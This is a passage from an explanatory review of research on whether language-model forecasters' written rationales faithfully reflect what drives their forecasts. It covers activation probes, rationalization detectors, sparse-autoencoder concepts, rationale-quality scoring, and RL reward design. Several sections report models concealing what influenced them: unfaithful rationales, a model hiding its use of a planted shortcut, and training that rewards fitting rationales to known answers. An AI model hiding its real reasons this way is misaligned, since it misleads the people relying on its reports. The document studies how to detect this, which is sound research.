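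The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the preferences were random, and the same models without the training had correlations near zero. When the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. This is some of the best evidence that a model can report what drives its decisions, at least when a few named features determine them.

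These results can't show whether people or models have more insight, because nobody has given both the same task here. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary forecasting questions, which don't share a common set of cues to weigh. Basketball would be a good place to try it, because the 59 games already have 531 forecasts and the scouting reports describe the teams in similar terms. A researcher could fit weights for statistics such as turnovers and free throws, ask the model to state its own weights, and check whether the two agree.

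## Reading the influences from a model's internal activations

When a model states how much weight it gave each factor, that statement can be as unfaithful as any rationale. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand of these numbers, and each of its layers revises the list. A probe, the kind of small classifier that Boppana and colleagues used to predict exam answers, reads the activations without changing the model.

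### Turning thousands of tokens into one estimate

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the small forecaster from their removal and insertion tests. Each probe uses the activations from one of the model's 36 layers and estimates the probability that the model's answer will prove correct. The training labels record only whether the answer was right, not which articles influenced it.

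A typical prompt has about 3,000 tokens, and the reasoning trace adds more, so a probe has to compress thousands of lists into one. This step is called *pooling*. Let x₁, …, x_N be the activations for the N tokens. Mean pooling takes the plain average:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

Attention pooling, which EleutherAI proposed for probes, takes a weighted average instead:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N, with aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ).

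Here q is a list of numbers the probe learns. Tokens whose activations match q closely get more weight, so a few informative words can outweigh a page of background.

Covariance pooling, which the interpretability company Goodfire developed for models of DNA, records which patterns occur together. The probe learns two sets of patterns, l₁, …, l_k and r₁, …, r_k, and calculates for every pair

(1/N) Σᵢ (l_a · xᵢ)(r_b · xᵢ).

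Suppose two patterns both have strengths of 1, 0, 1, 0 over four tokens. Each pattern's average is 0.5, and so is the average of their products. If the second pattern is instead 0, 1, 0, 1, the averages don't change, but the average product falls to 0. Covariance pooling can distinguish these two cases, which are identical under mean pooling. With k = 64, covariance pooling produces a table of 4,096 numbers.

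Whichever method it uses, the probe multiplies each pooled number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability p. Training penalizes the probe by −log p if the answer was right and −log(1 − p) if the answer was wrong. This is a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is lowest when p matches the real frequency of correct answers.

### Better calibrated than the stated probability

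Sarfati and colleagues compared their best covariance probe with the model's stated probabilities on 302 test questions, with ten rollouts each. To measure calibration, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. This *expected calibration error* was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

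The model was overconfident mostly when it gave high probabilities. Answers it put at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it put at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. It was overconfident even though the prompt explained a version of the Brier score and included an instruction to maximize it.

But the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probe scored 0.756 and the stated probabilities 0.758, where guessing would score 0.5.

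This makes the calibration result less impressive. If the ranking is equally good, a simple correction based on accuracy on past questions might fix the stated probabilities without access to activations, for instance by replacing every 0.93 with 0.70 and every 0.75 with 0.44. The probe was trained on thousands of past outcomes, while the stated probabilities were left uncorrected. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did correct the stated confidence. For a model trained to be well calibrated, the corrected confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better.

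The choice of probe may also make the result look slightly better than it is. The researchers tried three types of pooling at 36 layers and seven points in the text, 756 combinations in all, and they justify their choice partly by scores on the same test questions.

Two general-purpose models provide better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated probability, because the researchers chose the probes for these models using separate validation questions.

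| | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

A correction that only rescales the stated probabilities can't change their ranking, so it can't explain the higher AUROC. But some of the advantage may come from text that the probe wasn't supposed to use, because GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the trace before the probe's input ended. In the 423 rollouts without this problem, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval that includes zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, the advantage was still 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149) after the researchers removed rollouts that already contained a probability in the middle of the trace. So at least one of the three models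 had usable information about its own accuracy that its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

### A signal that is there before the reasoning

Probes that read Eternis-Forecaster 8B's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. This fits the finding that the larger Eternis model gives nearly the same confidence when forced to answer immediately. Similarly, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found in *No Answer Needed* that, before the models wrote any tokens, probes could predict whether they would answer trivia questions correctly, and were better predictors than the models' stated confidence.

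All ten rollouts of a question share the same prompt, so a probe that reads only the prompt gives them all the same estimate. The probe can identify questions that the model tends to get right, but these may just be the easy ones. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model has already made its forecast by the end of the prompt and estimated how good it is.

Eternis-Forecaster 8B is right about 90% of the time when an article in the prompt contains the answer and about 30% of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy is 37%, so by a rough calculation about 12% of prompts contain the answer. A probe that detected only whether the prompt contains the answer would predict whether the model is right with an AUROC of about 0.63, roughly halfway from chance (0.5) to 0.76. Other signs of an easy question could account for much of the remaining difference.

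*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by predicting one model's accuracy from another model's activations. On full sets of trivia and mathematics questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Models therefore seem to have a little private information about what they can recall. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on forecasting questions.

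### What the probe adds to a removal test

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for unmentioned influences, using a different probe from the well-calibrated one. This probe used attention pooling at layer 20 and had an AUROC of 0.747. They applied it to the 1,303 removals and 489 insertions described earlier and compared the change in its estimate with the change in the stated probability.

The researchers call the probe a "lie detector". Over all 1,792 cases, the sizes of the changes in the probe's estimate and in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 removals where the forecast moved but the wording of the trace didn't change by more than the noise floor, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

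That name is too strong. It would have been much more surprising if the probe's estimate hadn't changed, because a probe for correctness and a stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is right. If removing an article lowers the stated probability from 0.70 to 0.60, a reasonable probe's estimate should fall too, whether or not the trace mentions the article. The model also computes its stated probability from its activations, so a real change in the forecast requires some change in them.

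The link may be even closer than this suggests. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether a model's answers were right from whether the model thought they were. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions on mathematics and film casts, then judged their own answers. Lu found the direction in activation space that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones in one subject, then tested it in the other subject on only the right answers that the model had rejected and the wrong answers that it had endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher, so the direction apparently tracked the model's opinion more than the truth. Lu used simpler probes and deliberately chose difficult cases, but the result suggests that a correctness probe can largely measure confidence.

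The comparison with the reasoning traces is also uneven. The correlation of 0.215 between forecast changes and trace changes covers only removals, while the probe's correlation of 0.565 also includes insertions. The insertions probably moved forecasts much further than most removals did. If they also moved the probe further, combining the two groups would raise the correlation even if the probe did worse within each group. Sarfati and colleagues don't report the probe's correlation for removals alone.

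The benchmark for predicting the direction of the change could be higher than 50%. If most removals lower the model's confidence, always guessing "lower" would be right most of the time without looking at any activations. The 78.5% also comes from only 107 cases, so its margin of error is about 8 points even if the cases were independent.

Many of the 107 silent cases could also be chance variation between runs. The probe seems to read the same rollouts that produced the stated probabilities. If so, a rollout that happens to be confident will raise both the probe's reading and the stated probability, and the two will move in the same direction even if removing the article had no effect. One of the researchers' own checks fits this explanation. They matched each silent case with one in which the forecast moved equally far and the trace also changed. The probe moved by 0.065 on average in the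 silent cases and 0.088 in the others. They conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but one would also expect smaller shifts if more of the silent cases were noise.

Even if all these figures are right, the method doesn't identify an influence that a removal test would miss. Suppose the prompt for the rate cut contains the governor's speech and the market price, and the probe estimates a 0.62 chance that the forecast is right. That number doesn't show which of the two mattered. A researcher has to delete the price and rerun the model to find out, and the new stated probability already shows whether the forecast moved. The probe would be more useful where the stated probability hides a change, for example through rounding, but the experiment doesn't examine those cases separately.

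Four of the six researchers work for Goodfire, and the other two work for Eternis, which makes the forecaster. Goodfire's automated research platform ran the experiments, with human feedback and review. Goodfire has an interest in showing that probes are useful, so an outside replication would help. Eternis has less to gain from a finding that its model is overconfident and easily misled.

### Training a probe on influence itself

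A probe could instead learn to recognize influence directly. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using three small models and multiple-choice questions with planted hints. They trained probes to distinguish answers that the hint had changed from answers that the model gave both with and without the hint. They used only traces in which a keyword search found no mention of the hint.

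Probes that read the activations at the end of the trace did this better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace and was told how the hint had been given. Even before the reasoning began, probes predicted which answers the hint would change, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. This result is more relevant than the one on forecasts because the probe distinguishes an answer that depended on the hint from an identical answer that didn't.

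However, finding the hint in a model's activations does not show that the hint affected its answer. For two of the models, a probe applied at the end of the trace could recover the hinted option at least 86% of the time, and it worked well even when the model had rejected the hint.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, using a decoder that answers questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave that model the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, its answers didn't reveal that it had, but the decoder's could.

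All these experiments use hints that the researchers planted. For a forecaster, one could run removal tests on a few thousand questions, record how far each article moved the forecast, and train a probe to predict those effects from a single run. The probe could then be used on new forecasts without deleting any articles. But its training data would contain the same errors as the removal tests, which can miss the influence of articles that repeat each other. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

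### A forecast that splits into named concepts

Probes like those of Sarfati and colleagues give an estimate without an explanation, because their weights apply to activations with no obvious meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* can help by converting each list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as dates or a kind of disease.

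A feature can be associated with a behaviour without causing it. In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) looked for features linked to the use of remembered outcomes in forecasts about past events. In the model Gemma 3 27B, they found two candidate features associated with respecting the date in the prompt and three associated with using later knowledge. When they artificially changed the features' activity, only one had a useful effect. Amplifying it made the model less likely to name, for example, an acquisition that a company made after the date in the prompt. Suppressing the features associated with later knowledge did not have the same effect.

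Shen used a sparse autoencoder to build a clinical trial forecaster that can explain its own predictions. The autoencoder produces 65,536 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model saw passages that did and didn't activate a feature, then proposed a name for it. Another model, given only the name, had to pick out which of twelve new passages activated the feature. The feature passed if this model made at most two errors. Of the 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed, and Shen calls these *concepts*.

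The forecaster is a logistic regression on which concepts a protocol contains:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + Σ wⱼzⱼ,

where P is the probability that the trial stops early, and zⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 if not. For this task, training on 6,000 past trials left 162 concepts with a weight other than zero. Each concept that is present multiplies the odds by exp(wⱼ), so the forecast splits exactly into separate contributions. Shen gives the example of a trial of treatments for rectal cancer:

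| Concept found in the protocol | Effect on the odds of stopping early |
|---|---|
| Earlier treatment within a specific time window | × 1.25 |
| Specific tumour stage or grade | × 1.25 |
| Specific drugs or classes of drug | × 0.65 |
| Severe or advanced disease | × 0.70 |
| Specific cancer subtypes or parts of the body | × 0.78 |
| The other 30 concepts combined | × 1.92 |

The starting odds are 1, so the product, 1.06, gives a probability of 0.52. Nothing else can affect the probability. In the deletion test described earlier, removing the passages that this probe cites changed its forecast by 0.133 on average, compared with 0.051 for random passages. The ratio of these two changes, 2.6, is about twice the ratio for the language models' rationales. However, the probe did no better than the language models on the number of participants.

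This explanation is faithful by construction, but it can still mislead. The five concepts named in the example multiply to 0.55, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36. On their own they suggest that the trial will finish, but the 30 unnamed concepts reverse the forecast. The names are also often unreliable. The passage cited for "specific cancer subtypes" is about people with limited legal capacity. When Shen named the probe's features again and tested the names on fresh passages, 46% passed, and only 25% passed a harder test that included passages with weak activation.

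### What the evidence did to the language model

Shen's main use for the probe is to advise a stronger language model. The evidence takes the form of short lines, each with a concept, the outcome it favours and how strongly. For the rectal cancer trial, one line reported that trials requiring laboratory confirmation of cancer had clearly more often stopped early. The language model reads these lines along with the protocol. These are the results for deepseek-v4-flash on 250 protocols per task, as balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%:

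| | No evidence | Evidence | Evidence with directions inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the trial stop early? | 61.0% | 71.2% | 42.8% |
| Will there be serious adverse events? | 66.4% | 77.5% | 54.7% |
| Will it last longer than the median? | 66.0% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Will it enrol more than the median? | 57.2% | 67.6% | 47.3% |
| Will any participants drop out? | 52.8% | 64.9% | 49.4% |

The gains are large but slightly overstated, because Shen used the same protocols to choose the best way of presenting the evidence for each task and to measure the gains. With one method for all five tasks, the average gain was 9.1 points instead of 10.6. Giving the model the names of the concepts without their directions and strengths didn't help.

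The inverted evidence works as an insertion test. Shen reversed every line, so that a concept associated with stopping early appeared to favour completion. The accuracy of deepseek-v4-flash then fell below its level without evidence on all five tasks, and the drop was significant on four. On two of them it did far worse than guessing, which shows that it was following the lines even when they were false. GPT-5.6-terra was harder to mislead. Correct evidence raised its accuracy on early stopping from 62.9% to 70.8%, while inverted evidence lowered it only to 59.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

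The evidence clearly influenced the language models, but the exact account of the probe's forecast doesn't apply to theirs. deepseek-v4-flash can ignore a line, give it too much weight or combine it with something in the protocol, and its rationale may not mention any of this. Shen's deletion tests on the models' rationales didn't include the concept evidence. Such a test would be fairly easy because the evidence comes in about ten short lines. A researcher could delete or reverse one line at a time and check whether the lines that moved the forecast are the ones the rationale cites.

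## Whether better rationales come with more accurate forecasts

An unfaithful rationale could still be useful if readers could judge from its quality how far to trust the forecast. They can check whether a rationale uses base rates or considers opposing evidence long before anyone can score the forecast. The best evidence on whether forecasts with these features are more accurate comes from rationales written by people.

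### Sixty patterns in human rationales

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which participants gave probabilities and could add a written reason. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 forecasts with rationales, and half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

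The researchers defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers*, and recorded in advance how they expected each one to relate to accuracy. GPT-4o then read every rationale, along with the question and the forecast, and rated each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). These are six of the patterns:

| Pattern | What counts | Expected link with accuracy |
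|---|---|---|
| Statistical reasoning | Using past cases or data, for instance to find a base rate | Positive |
| Timing | Taking account of the time left before the question resolves | Positive |
| Fact based | Consisting mostly of statements that a reader could check | Positive |
| Simplification bias | Reducing a complex situation to a simple view | Negative |
| Extreme confidence | Treating the outcome as nearly certain | Negative |
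| Forecast and rationale misalign | Favouring a different outcome from the number, or expressing a different degree of certainty | Negative |

Ten patterns appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including any assessment of whether a source was credible, and the researchers dropped them. They combined the other fifty into one score with LASSO, a form of linear regression that discards weak predictors. If xᵢⱼ is the rating of rationale i on pattern j, and yᵢ is the accuracy of the forecast, LASSO chooses the weights b that minimize

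Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

The second term penalizes the size of the weights, so a pattern that adds little gets a weight of exactly zero. To avoid testing the score on the data used to fit it, the researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions, scored the rationales for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rationale had a score. For single forecasts, 19 patterns had nonzero weights. Agreement between forecast and rationale had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence had the largest negative weight.

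### How closely the score follows accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single forecast against the crowd:

d = (c − o)² − (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast, c is the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts, and o is the outcome. If the crowd is at 0.60, the forecaster gives 0.70 and the event happens, d is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. A positive number means that the forecaster beat the crowd. The comparison also makes some allowance for how hard the question was.

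To measure a forecaster's accuracy over a season, they averaged the person's daily Brier scores on each question, calculated how many standard deviations better or worse this was than other participants' scores, and averaged the results over questions. They had enough rationales to do this in 1,770 cases, each covering one person in one season. Unlike d, this measure rewards people for updating their forecasts as news arrives.

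| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reasoning patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Score from older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The older methods mostly count words of various kinds, such as words about emotions or the future.

A correlation of 0.19 means the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. But luck limits how well anything can predict a single forecast's accuracy, since someone who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will look badly wrong one time in ten. When the researchers trained the score on one season and applied it to the next, its average correlation with single-forecast accuracy was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. Over a whole season, much of the luck averages out, and past accuracy was the better predictor, with a correlation of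 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the score.

GPT-4o's training data probably included the outcomes of many of these events, which could have led it to rate a forecast as overconfident because the forecast was wrong. The researchers therefore applied the score, with its weights unchanged, to 42,809 rationales from a later study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so exposure to the outcomes can't explain most of the original result.

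A more serious doubt is that GPT-4o was given the probability as well as the text. It needed the number to judge whether forecast and rationale agreed, but a forecast of 2% may have made a rationale look more confident than its wording did, so some of the 0.19 could come from the number. The older methods used only the text, which makes their 0.06 look worse by comparison. A baseline score built from the forecast and the crowd's median, without the text, would show how much the rationales add.

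Individual ratings also depend on how the researchers asked for them. When GPT-4o rated the misalignment pattern on its own, instead of with the other 59 patterns, it gave 497 of 500 rationales the highest rating. Although a single rating can't be taken literally, the combined score can still predict accuracy if the ratings rank rationales sensibly.

### Better at finding poor forecasts than excellent ones

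The researchers also sorted the forecasts by score into nine equal groups. Forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd's by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest by only 0.04. After that, accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

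The score therefore helps identify poor forecasts but does little to distinguish good ones from excellent ones. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best-scoring rationales. The median of those was hardly better than the median of all thirty, probably because a median already gives little weight to a few bad forecasts. Selecting people whose rationales scored well on average worked better.

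### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, other participants rated some of the rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the team's training. Across the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, and the pattern score correlated at 0.23. Across the 141 forecasters with enough rated rationales, the correlations were 0.40 for the ratings and 0.50 for the pattern score, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

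Disagreement between raters doesn't explain the 0.07. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings, enough to average out most of the noise.

The raters seem to have found rationales plausible for reasons largely unrelated to the accuracy of the forecasts. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. They also gave a lot of credit for facts. But once the researchers controlled for the other patterns, extreme confidence had almost no effect on the ratings, even though it was the strongest sign of a poor forecast.

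The comparison with GPT-4o is somewhat unfair to the raters. They didn't see the probability, so they couldn't notice when it clashed with the text. They were also judging usefulness, while the researchers had fitted the pattern score to accuracy. In the 2025 data, participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts, and these ratings did slightly better than the pattern score on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16). The pattern score still did better on forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). So software's scores for rationales aren't always better than people's ratings. But these participants also preferred longer rationales (a correlation of 0.53), which is worrying for readers of language models' rationales, since a model can write a long, factual text about any forecast.

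### A high score for an unfaithful rationale

The people in the tournament had no incentive to score well on these markers, which didn't exist yet. Those who mentioned a base rate had probably looked one up, and people who look up base rates tend to forecast well. The correlations therefore show that the style of a rationale is evidence of its author's skill, but not that adding a base rate would improve the forecast. The relationship might not hold if someone trained a model to score well on the markers.

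The tournament included an experiment that comes close to testing whether a better style brings better forecasts. The organizers randomly assigned some participants to training in probability, which covered base rates and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had this training with 199 who had none. The training clearly raised their ratings for statistical reasoning and use of facts, among other patterns, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations below average. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit to accuracy, and trained newcomers appeared more accurate in the first of the three seasons.

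Nor do the markers measure faithfulness. Suppose a language model puts the chance of a rate cut at 0.70 and gives this rationale:

> The bank has usually cut rates when unemployment was rising this fast. The meeting is five weeks away, which leaves time for only one more inflation report. The governor said last week that weak hiring was a concern. A cut is likely but far from certain, because high inflation could still delay it.

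This rationale should score well. It has a base rate, the time remaining, checkable facts and a consideration on the other side, and "likely but far from certain" fits 0.70. But if the forecast really depends on the market price, as in the original rate cut example, the rationale is unfaithful. Its score would be the same, because the scoring doesn't involve deleting evidence and running the forecast again.

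The misalignment pattern doesn't test faithfulness, because it only checks whether the text fits the number. A model that produced 0.70 first and then wrote a text to match would pass. A faithful rationale might do worse. For example, "The market is at 0.75, and I went slightly lower" has no base rate, no timing and only one fact, but it could be a complete account of how a model reached an accurate forecast.

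### Rationales written by language models

There is little evidence on language models. Nobody seems to have tested the sixty patterns on model-written rationales, or published a correlation between the quality of individual model rationales and the Brier scores of the forecasts they accompany.

There are reasons to expect a weaker relationship than in people. The Metaculus prompt asks outright for some of these patterns, such as the time left, so nearly all the bots' rationales will show them whether or not the forecast is any good. Models also rarely write the one-line hunches that probably make up much of the bottom of the human range, where most of the predictive power was. If scores for model rationales vary only a fraction u as much as scores for human ones, and everything else about the relationship stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

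r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.19 and u = 1/3, the correlation falls to about 0.06.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares five models. A language model acting as judge rated their reasoning from 1 to 5 on choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis, fit between reasoning and forecast, and recognition of uncertainty. These are the averages, with Brier scores on the 100 events used for such experiments and on the whole benchmark:

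| | Reasoning score | Brier score, 100 events | Brier score, 1,367 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.173 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.196 | 0.219 |

Models with better reasoning scores tended to make better forecasts. The rank correlation is 0.90 on the 100 events and 0.70 on the whole benchmark. With only five models, a random ordering would produce correlations at least this high about 4% and 12% of the time. The reasoning scores of the middle three models are also within 0.16 points of each other, so small errors by the judge could change their order.

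Even a perfect correlation between rationale quality and accuracy across stronger and weaker models would be of limited use to a customer who always uses the same system. That customer needs to know whether the system's better rationales come with its better forecasts.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to this question by comparing correct and incorrect forecasts. Six models forecast past events using only articles from before a simulated date. In some conditions, they also had to submit a causal graph, a set of dated events with links showing which events led to others. Once the outcome was known, another system searched for evidence and built its own graph of what had caused it.

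The researchers graded the forecasts against this hindsight graph. *Key-event recall* is the share of the hindsight graph's five most important events that the forecaster's graph also contained. *Source precision* is the share of the forecaster's sources that the hindsight system also used.

| | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Key-event recall, graph without search | 5.1% | 4.7% |
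| Key-event recall, graph with search | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Source precision, search without graph | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Source precision, search with graph | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Only the last row shows a large difference. The gap in key-event recall with search amounts to finding 0.54 of the five events instead of 0.40.

The 15-point gap in source precision may not reflect better use of evidence. Better news coverage could make some questions easier to forecast and their relevant sources easier to find. The hindsight system also knew the outcome, so its choice of sources may favour forecasters who happened to lean the right way. The pattern didn't hold for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had higher source precision on its incorrect forecasts. Human annotators also checked 492 events in the hindsight graphs and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event.

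Having to build a graph added visible structure but, as with the trained newcomers, didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Models that only searched were right 68.8% of the time, and those that also built a graph were right 64.4% of the time.

Chi and colleagues graded events and sources, not the written rationales. A direct test would take little work, because the Metaculus bots already write five rationales per question. A researcher could score all five and check whether the better ones come with forecasts closer to the outcome. All five come from the same model and address the same question, so differences in model ability or question difficulty couldn't explain the result.

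### Models that read one another's rationales

If rationales contain useful information about a question, reading them should make other forecasters more accurate. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. Models in groups of three first forecast alone. Each then read the other two models' rationales and probabilities and could revise its forecast. The group's forecast was the median of the three forecasts.

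Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while uniform groups contained three copies of one of these models. Gemini had condensed comments on Metaculus into three separate parts of background information, and either every model in a group got all three parts or each got a different one. The researchers measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

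| | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed group, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Uniform group, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Uniform group, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Only the first change is statistically significant, and it would narrowly fail a strict correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. It is also small, equivalent to raising the typical probability on the actual outcome from 0.606 to 0.618. The Brier score for the same groups improved from 0.162 to 0.153.

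The groups probably didn't benefit by pooling their information, though Schneider and Schramm had expected them to. Mixed groups improved about as much when every model had the same background information as when each had a different part. The background also made no clear difference to the first forecasts. Having all of it rather than none lowered log loss by 0.038 for the mixed groups' models and 0.008 for the others, and both differences could be due to chance. But the 95% interval around 0.038 runs from a benefit of about 0.11 to a harm of about 0.04, so the information could still have helped more than the discussion did.

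It's also unclear whether the rationales helped, because the models always received them together with the probabilities. Suppose the first forecasts are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, with a median of 0.70. If each model ignores the rationales and moves to the average of the three numbers, the median becomes 0.75. Averaging can improve accuracy when forecasters make different errors. It would do little for three copies of one model, which tend to make the same errors, so it could explain why only the mixed groups improved.

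A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing some groups only the probabilities and others only the rationales, with every probability removed. If the rationales alone improved the forecasts, they would contain something useful, but they still might not reflect what drove the model's probabilities.

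## What happens when training rewards the rationale

In the geopolitical tournament, the style of a rationale was a sign of accuracy partly because nobody was trying to score well on style. Developers who train a forecaster can reward only the probability, or they can reward the rationale too. If they reward the rationale, the model will learn to write whatever earns points.

### Training that scores only the number

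Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 questions that software had generated. Each prompt contained news headlines from before the forecast date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability p, and received the reward

R = −(p − y)²,

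where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. An answer with no readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward.

To learn from these rewards, the model has to answer each question several times. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes all the text in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and all the text in the others less likely.

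Suppose the true probability of a rate cut is 0.70 and four rollouts give 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. These are their advantages:

| Forecast | If the bank cuts | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing by the spread of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.60 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.70 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.80 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

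If the bank cuts, training most strongly reinforces the rollout with a forecast of 0.80, although the correct probability was 0.70. Over many similar questions, a forecast of 0.70 earns the highest average reward.

The last column shows that a detail of the training can easily undo this. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards are more spread out when the bank doesn't cut, so the division shrinks the large penalty for a confident mistake more than it shrinks the gain for a confident success. In this example, that makes 0.80 the best answer, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

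Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. In one trace, the model described a probability as "extremely low, almost zero", then answered exactly 0. In another, it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something".

The best version used a related method without the division and combined seven runs per question. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market price. Combining runs doesn't explain the whole improvement, since a version trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199 with single runs.

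The model was trained on each question only once. When it was trained on the same questions repeatedly instead, it learned the outcomes, which would also have taught it to write rationales to fit answers it already had.

This reward affects the rationale only through the probability. If a sentence in the trace helps the model reach a better probability, training will tend to reinforce it. A sentence that has no effect on the probability is equally likely to appear in good and bad rollouts, so training gives no consistent signal about it. Suppose the market price drives the forecast of a rate cut, but the trace attributes the forecast to the governor's speech. The reward is the same as it would be if the trace cited the price, so this kind of training doesn't favor faithful rationales over unfaithful ones.

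### Five scoring rules and the length of the text

Training that rewards only the probability can still change the written reasoning a great deal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions about news events, each time using a different proper scoring rule as the reward. They used GRPO without the division and gave no reward for the reasoning.

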